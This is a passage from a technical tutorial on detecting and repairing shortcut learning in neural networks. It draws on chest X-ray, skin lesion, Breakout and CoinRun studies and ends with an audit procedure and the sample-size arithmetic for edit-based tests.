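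Cutting off the corner is a tempting alternative. Suppose a photograph is 240 pixels high and the watermark occupies the bottom 20 rows. Cropping those rows costs 8% of the picture, and software then stretches the rest to the original size. If the engineer crops only the photographs that the trained network receives, the rule stays in the network:

- **Watermark rule:** The network no longer sees the mark in the lower left, so it may mislabel horses that it recognised only by the mark. If an agency later prints the mark in the upper right, the crop misses it, and a zebra with the mark becomes a "horse".
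- **Corner rule:** The crop brings another part of the scene into the lower left corner, and the network responds to that instead. A pale stone there can produce the label "horse", while a mark in the upper right has no effect.

Retraining on cropped photographs is better, because if every mark was in the bottom 20 rows, neither rule helps the network on the new training set. Any marks elsewhere survive the crop, and the network can still learn a watermark rule from them. Even if none survive, the network hasn't been trained to ignore watermarks, so one that appears later may still affect its output.

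Cropping is also a poor diagnostic test. It can lower the accuracy of a network with either rule, as removing the watermark does.

### Hospital markers and body position in chest X-rays

The metal token that Geirhos and colleagues mention as a shortcut for pneumonia comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images.

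To test whether networks used this difference, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals but kept the overall share at 5%. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on images from the same hospitals but was only 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used differences between the hospitals, but it does not show which ones.

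Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital each image came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Its average heatmap was especially strong in the corners. In individual images, the heatmap highlighted the token that technicians place in a corner to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers did not remove, replace or move a token, so the network could have been relying on either the token or the corner. They also made these heatmaps only for the network that named hospitals, so the maps don't explain how the other networks detected pneumonia.

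In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on COVID-19 images from one source and images without COVID-19 from another. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Heatmaps highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, as well as the lungs. The researchers also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and the generators often changed the markers and edges too.

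The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. They measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the network gave for COVID-19. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. If $r$ of $n$ random patches have a larger effect than the marker, the $p$-value is

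$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

The reported values of 0.001 and 0.005 mean that no random patch had a larger effect in the positive image and four did in the negative one. Because the swap is a substitution, it shows that the kind of marker mattered, but not whether the same marker would have had that effect elsewhere in the image.

Another edit tested position. The shoulders tended to be at the top edge in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57. Only four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners had a larger effect. This suggests a mixed rule that depends on both the object and its position ("shoulders, at the top"). However, the marker results come from one pair of X-rays and the shoulder results from one image. The comparisons with 1,000 random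 patches show that the effects were unusual within those images, but they don't show how many patients would be affected.

The difference in body position also appeared in the second dataset, which the researchers used as an external test. A network can therefore do fairly well at a new hospital while still using a position shortcut. A crossed test avoids this problem because the auditor chooses the positions.

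Later work still relies on heatmaps for similar claims. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations. It describes these only as "possibly" showing shortcuts, which is the right degree of caution. The evidence for the main claims about X-rays is therefore uneven:

| Claim | Evidence |
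|---|---|
| Pneumonia networks used differences between hospitals (Zech and colleagues) | Experiment with the training data |
| A token helped a network to identify the hospital (Zech and colleagues) | Heatmaps |
| Markers affected predictions of COVID-19 (DeGrave and colleagues) | Heatmaps, image generators and swapped markers |
| Shoulders at the top raised predictions of COVID-19 (DeGrave and colleagues) | Heatmaps and moved shoulders |
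| The diaphragm affected predictions of COVID-19 (DeGrave and colleagues) | Heatmaps |

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) tested both a shortcut and its repair, using photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Coloured patches, which are elliptical charts for calibrating colours, appeared beside 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones.

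The researchers trained a standard network, VGG16, to distinguish the two classes. When they replaced the patches in benign test images with generated skin, 21.1% of the labels changed to "malignant". When they inserted patches into 361 malignant images, 69.5% of the labels changed to "benign", and the share of these cancers that the network detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. An auditor who had only removed patches would have badly underestimated the danger, because the network still classified most benign lesions as benign without them.

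An inserted patch might also change the label by covering something important. To check this, Nauta and colleagues filled the same areas with generated skin, and the large drops in the probability of cancer disappeared. They conclude that the patches were responsible "and not their location". The control supports this only in that the covered skin did not matter. It does not show that a patch would have the same effect anywhere in the image, because they did not systematically vary its position. They also did not insert a different object, such as a grey ellipse, in the same place, so the network could have been responding to a calibration chart or to any strong colour near the edge.

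For the repair, they painted over the patches in the training images and trained the network again:

| Edit to the test images | Labels changed, original network | Labels changed, retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign images | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Patch inserted into malignant images | 69.5% | 33.5% |

Removing a patch hardly changed the retrained network's predictions, but adding one still made it miss a third of the cancers. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the network responded unpredictably to added patches because its training images contained none. Adding patches to malignant training images might work better, because treating a patch as a sign of a benign lesion would then cause errors during training. Their study did not test this.

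### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Such edits are easier in video games, because the game can redraw the whole scene after an object moves. Here the networks control agents, which are programs that choose actions and learn from rewards. This method is called reinforcement learning.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often knock out a column of bricks so that the ball passes through this "tunnel" and destroys bricks from behind. Heatmaps can be strong around the tunnel, and a popular interpretation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the heat should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the heat weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when the tunnel moved right.

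Moving only the bricks also changes the tunnel's position relative to the ball and paddle, which should matter to any good player. So the researchers also mirrored the ball and paddle, but the resulting heatmap still wasn't a mirror image of the original. They conclude that the heat depended strongly on location. This is evidence against a rule based only on objects, but the rule could still use position alone or both position and objects. Because the test measured heat rather than the paddle's movements, it challenges an interpretation of the heatmap more directly than it shows how the agent plays.

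In their experiment with another game, Amidar, the heatmaps often highlighted the score on the screen as strongly as the player. When the researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, the agent's reward fell by varying amounts, but the heatmap over the score stayed almost the same. An auditor who moves an object should therefore record the network's output as well as draw another heatmap.

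Atrey and colleagues also examined 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used heatmaps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The clearest experiment on position uses CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

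This is a relocation test, and its result points to a position rule. But the wall was also at the end, so the agents could instead have learned an object rule, to approach walls. The researchers checked this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its actions better than "go to the wall".

The system also had a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Its estimates were highest near the end of the level, just before the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A heatmap of the critic's output highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but it would not have shown an auditor that removing the coin had no discernible effect. The agent's actions did not follow the same pattern as the critic's estimates,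 so the two parts of the system had learned different rules.

A test like this needs a baseline, because an agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent in *CoinRun* collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The difference is too large to be chance, but the trained agent may only have been better at avoiding obstacles. Langosco and colleagues used a better control, calculating how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin. Agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so the coin may still have had a small effect on their actions.

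An agent may score low on unfamiliar levels because it pursues the wrong goal or because it plays badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also measures how well agents achieve the suspected wrong goal, which training never rewards. For an image classifier, the equivalent is to measure accuracy separately for each cue.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour on the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But the amount of variation an agent needs depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, the agents relied on its location unless the region where it could appear was quite large.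 Shifting photographs by a few pixels may therefore not be enough to stop an image model from relying on position.

The company Aligned AI tested a different repair, its proprietary ACE algorithm. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the algorithm used unlabelled test levels to generate two possible goals, one matching the coin and the other the right-hand end. A person then chose between them, and the retrained agent collected 71.7% of the coins. The company was testing its own method, but the result shows that a person may need to add little once the two rules have been separated.

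A repair may also need new internal features. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained helper programs on the test levels to decide when a CoinRun agent should ask an expert for its next move. A helper that received the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that received only the agent's internal features asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). The researchers conclude that the features do not represent the coin. The second helper may instead have relied on other cues that were easier to use, so testing directly whether the features represent the coin would give stronger evidence. If the conclusion is right, retraining only the last layer cannot repair such a network.

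Trinh and colleagues also let the agent ask for help when it was uncertain. It mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when passing the misplaced coin. Low confidence is therefore an unreliable sign that a model is following a position rule.

### The order of an audit

These cases suggest the following order for checking the horse classifier:

1. **Find a candidate region.** Use heatmaps, clusters of maps or a table of segments to decide where to look. Treat the result only as a lead.
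2. **Name the object and the position.** "The network uses the watermark" is too vague. "A watermark raises the horse score in any corner" predicts the result of an edit and can turn out to be false.
3. **Make the control images.** Cut out each watermark and paste it back in the same place.
4. **Run the crossed test.** Put the watermark and a comparable logo in both the lower left and another corner, and record all the scores and labels. Include zebra photographs, because adding a cue to another class can have a much larger effect than removing it.
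5. **Check for a mixed rule.** Calculate the interaction as well as the two main effects, and try more than one substitute and more than one new position.
6. **Report the counts.** For every edit, state how many photographs were eligible, how many the auditor edited and how many changed label, including edits that changed nothing.
7. **Repair the network and repeat the test.** A repair can replace a corner rule with a watermark rule, or stop the network from needing a cue without stopping it from reacting to one.

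Suppose an auditor edits 100 photographs that the network labels "horse", with these results:

| Edit | Labels that changed |
|---|---|
| Watermark pasted back in place | 3 |
| Watermark removed | 60 |
| Logo in the lower left instead | 57 |
| Watermark moved to the upper right | 8 |

The results point to an object rule, because the logo could rarely replace the watermark and moving the watermark made little difference. Moving it changed eight labels, while pasting it back, the control, changed three. If those three photographs were among the eight, five changed only after the move and none changed only in the control. If the move itself had no effect, a split this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time. The auditor should report a possible small effect of position and test more photographs.

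### How many photographs to edit

If moving the watermark changes no labels at all, the auditor still can't conclude that it never would. Let $p$ be the true share of photographs whose label would change. The probability of seeing no change in $n$ independent photographs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

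| Photographs edited, no label changed | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

By the same formula, the agent that passed through the wall in all 114 cases might still stop there up to 2.6% of the time. A two-sided interval is slightly wider, with an upper limit of 3.6% for 100 photographs. Zech and colleagues used a two-sided interval for a network that correctly identified all 449 test X-rays from an emergency department, and reported that its true accuracy could be as low as 99.18%.

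The sampled photographs must allow the edit. If only 5% of the photographs have a watermark, a random sample of 100 contains about five. If the label changed for none of those five, the true rate of change could still be as high as 45%. Moving one watermark to 100 places in the same photograph doesn't solve this, because results from one photograph are weak evidence about others.

Comparing two positions can take many more photographs. If removing the watermark changes 10% of labels in one corner and 50% in another, about 20 photographs per corner give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 25% and 35%, the auditor needs about 330 per corner for the same chance. These figures assume different photographs for each corner. Using the same ones for both usually reduces the number needed.

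### Cues that the test cannot reach

The crossed test starts with an object that someone already suspects. Nauta and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method, which also requires software that can outline the object. Random edits sometimes reveal other possible shortcuts. When the researchers painted over random areas of images without coloured patches, the predicted probability of cancer occasionally fell because they had covered ruler markings. These markings appear more often beside malignant lesions, so the model may use them as a shortcut too.

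Some cues are spread across the whole image. In the study by Zech and colleagues, an average of 35.7 out of 49 areas of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A single token may account for some of this spread, because each area's score in a deep network can depend on pixels well outside it. But the researchers also suspect subtle differences in image processing and compression, which an auditor can't cut out and move to another corner. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer, and the hospital's archive stored images from those scanners with inverted colours. An auditor could test that cue by inverting whole images, but the question of object or position would not apply to it.

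Position can also be legitimate evidence, as in the task with house numbers. A doctor who checks a breathing tube on an X-ray needs to know both whether the tube is there and where its tip is, so the correct rule uses both object and position. The crossed test can identify such a mixed rule, but the auditor needs medical knowledge to decide whether to keep it.

One repair is to shift the whole X-ray. This changes where the body is in the frame but leaves the tube in the same place relative to the lungs, so a network can learn to ignore position in the frame and still use position relative to the lungs. Another repair is to mirror the X-ray, which also breaks the link between a corner and a label but puts the heart on the wrong side of the chest.
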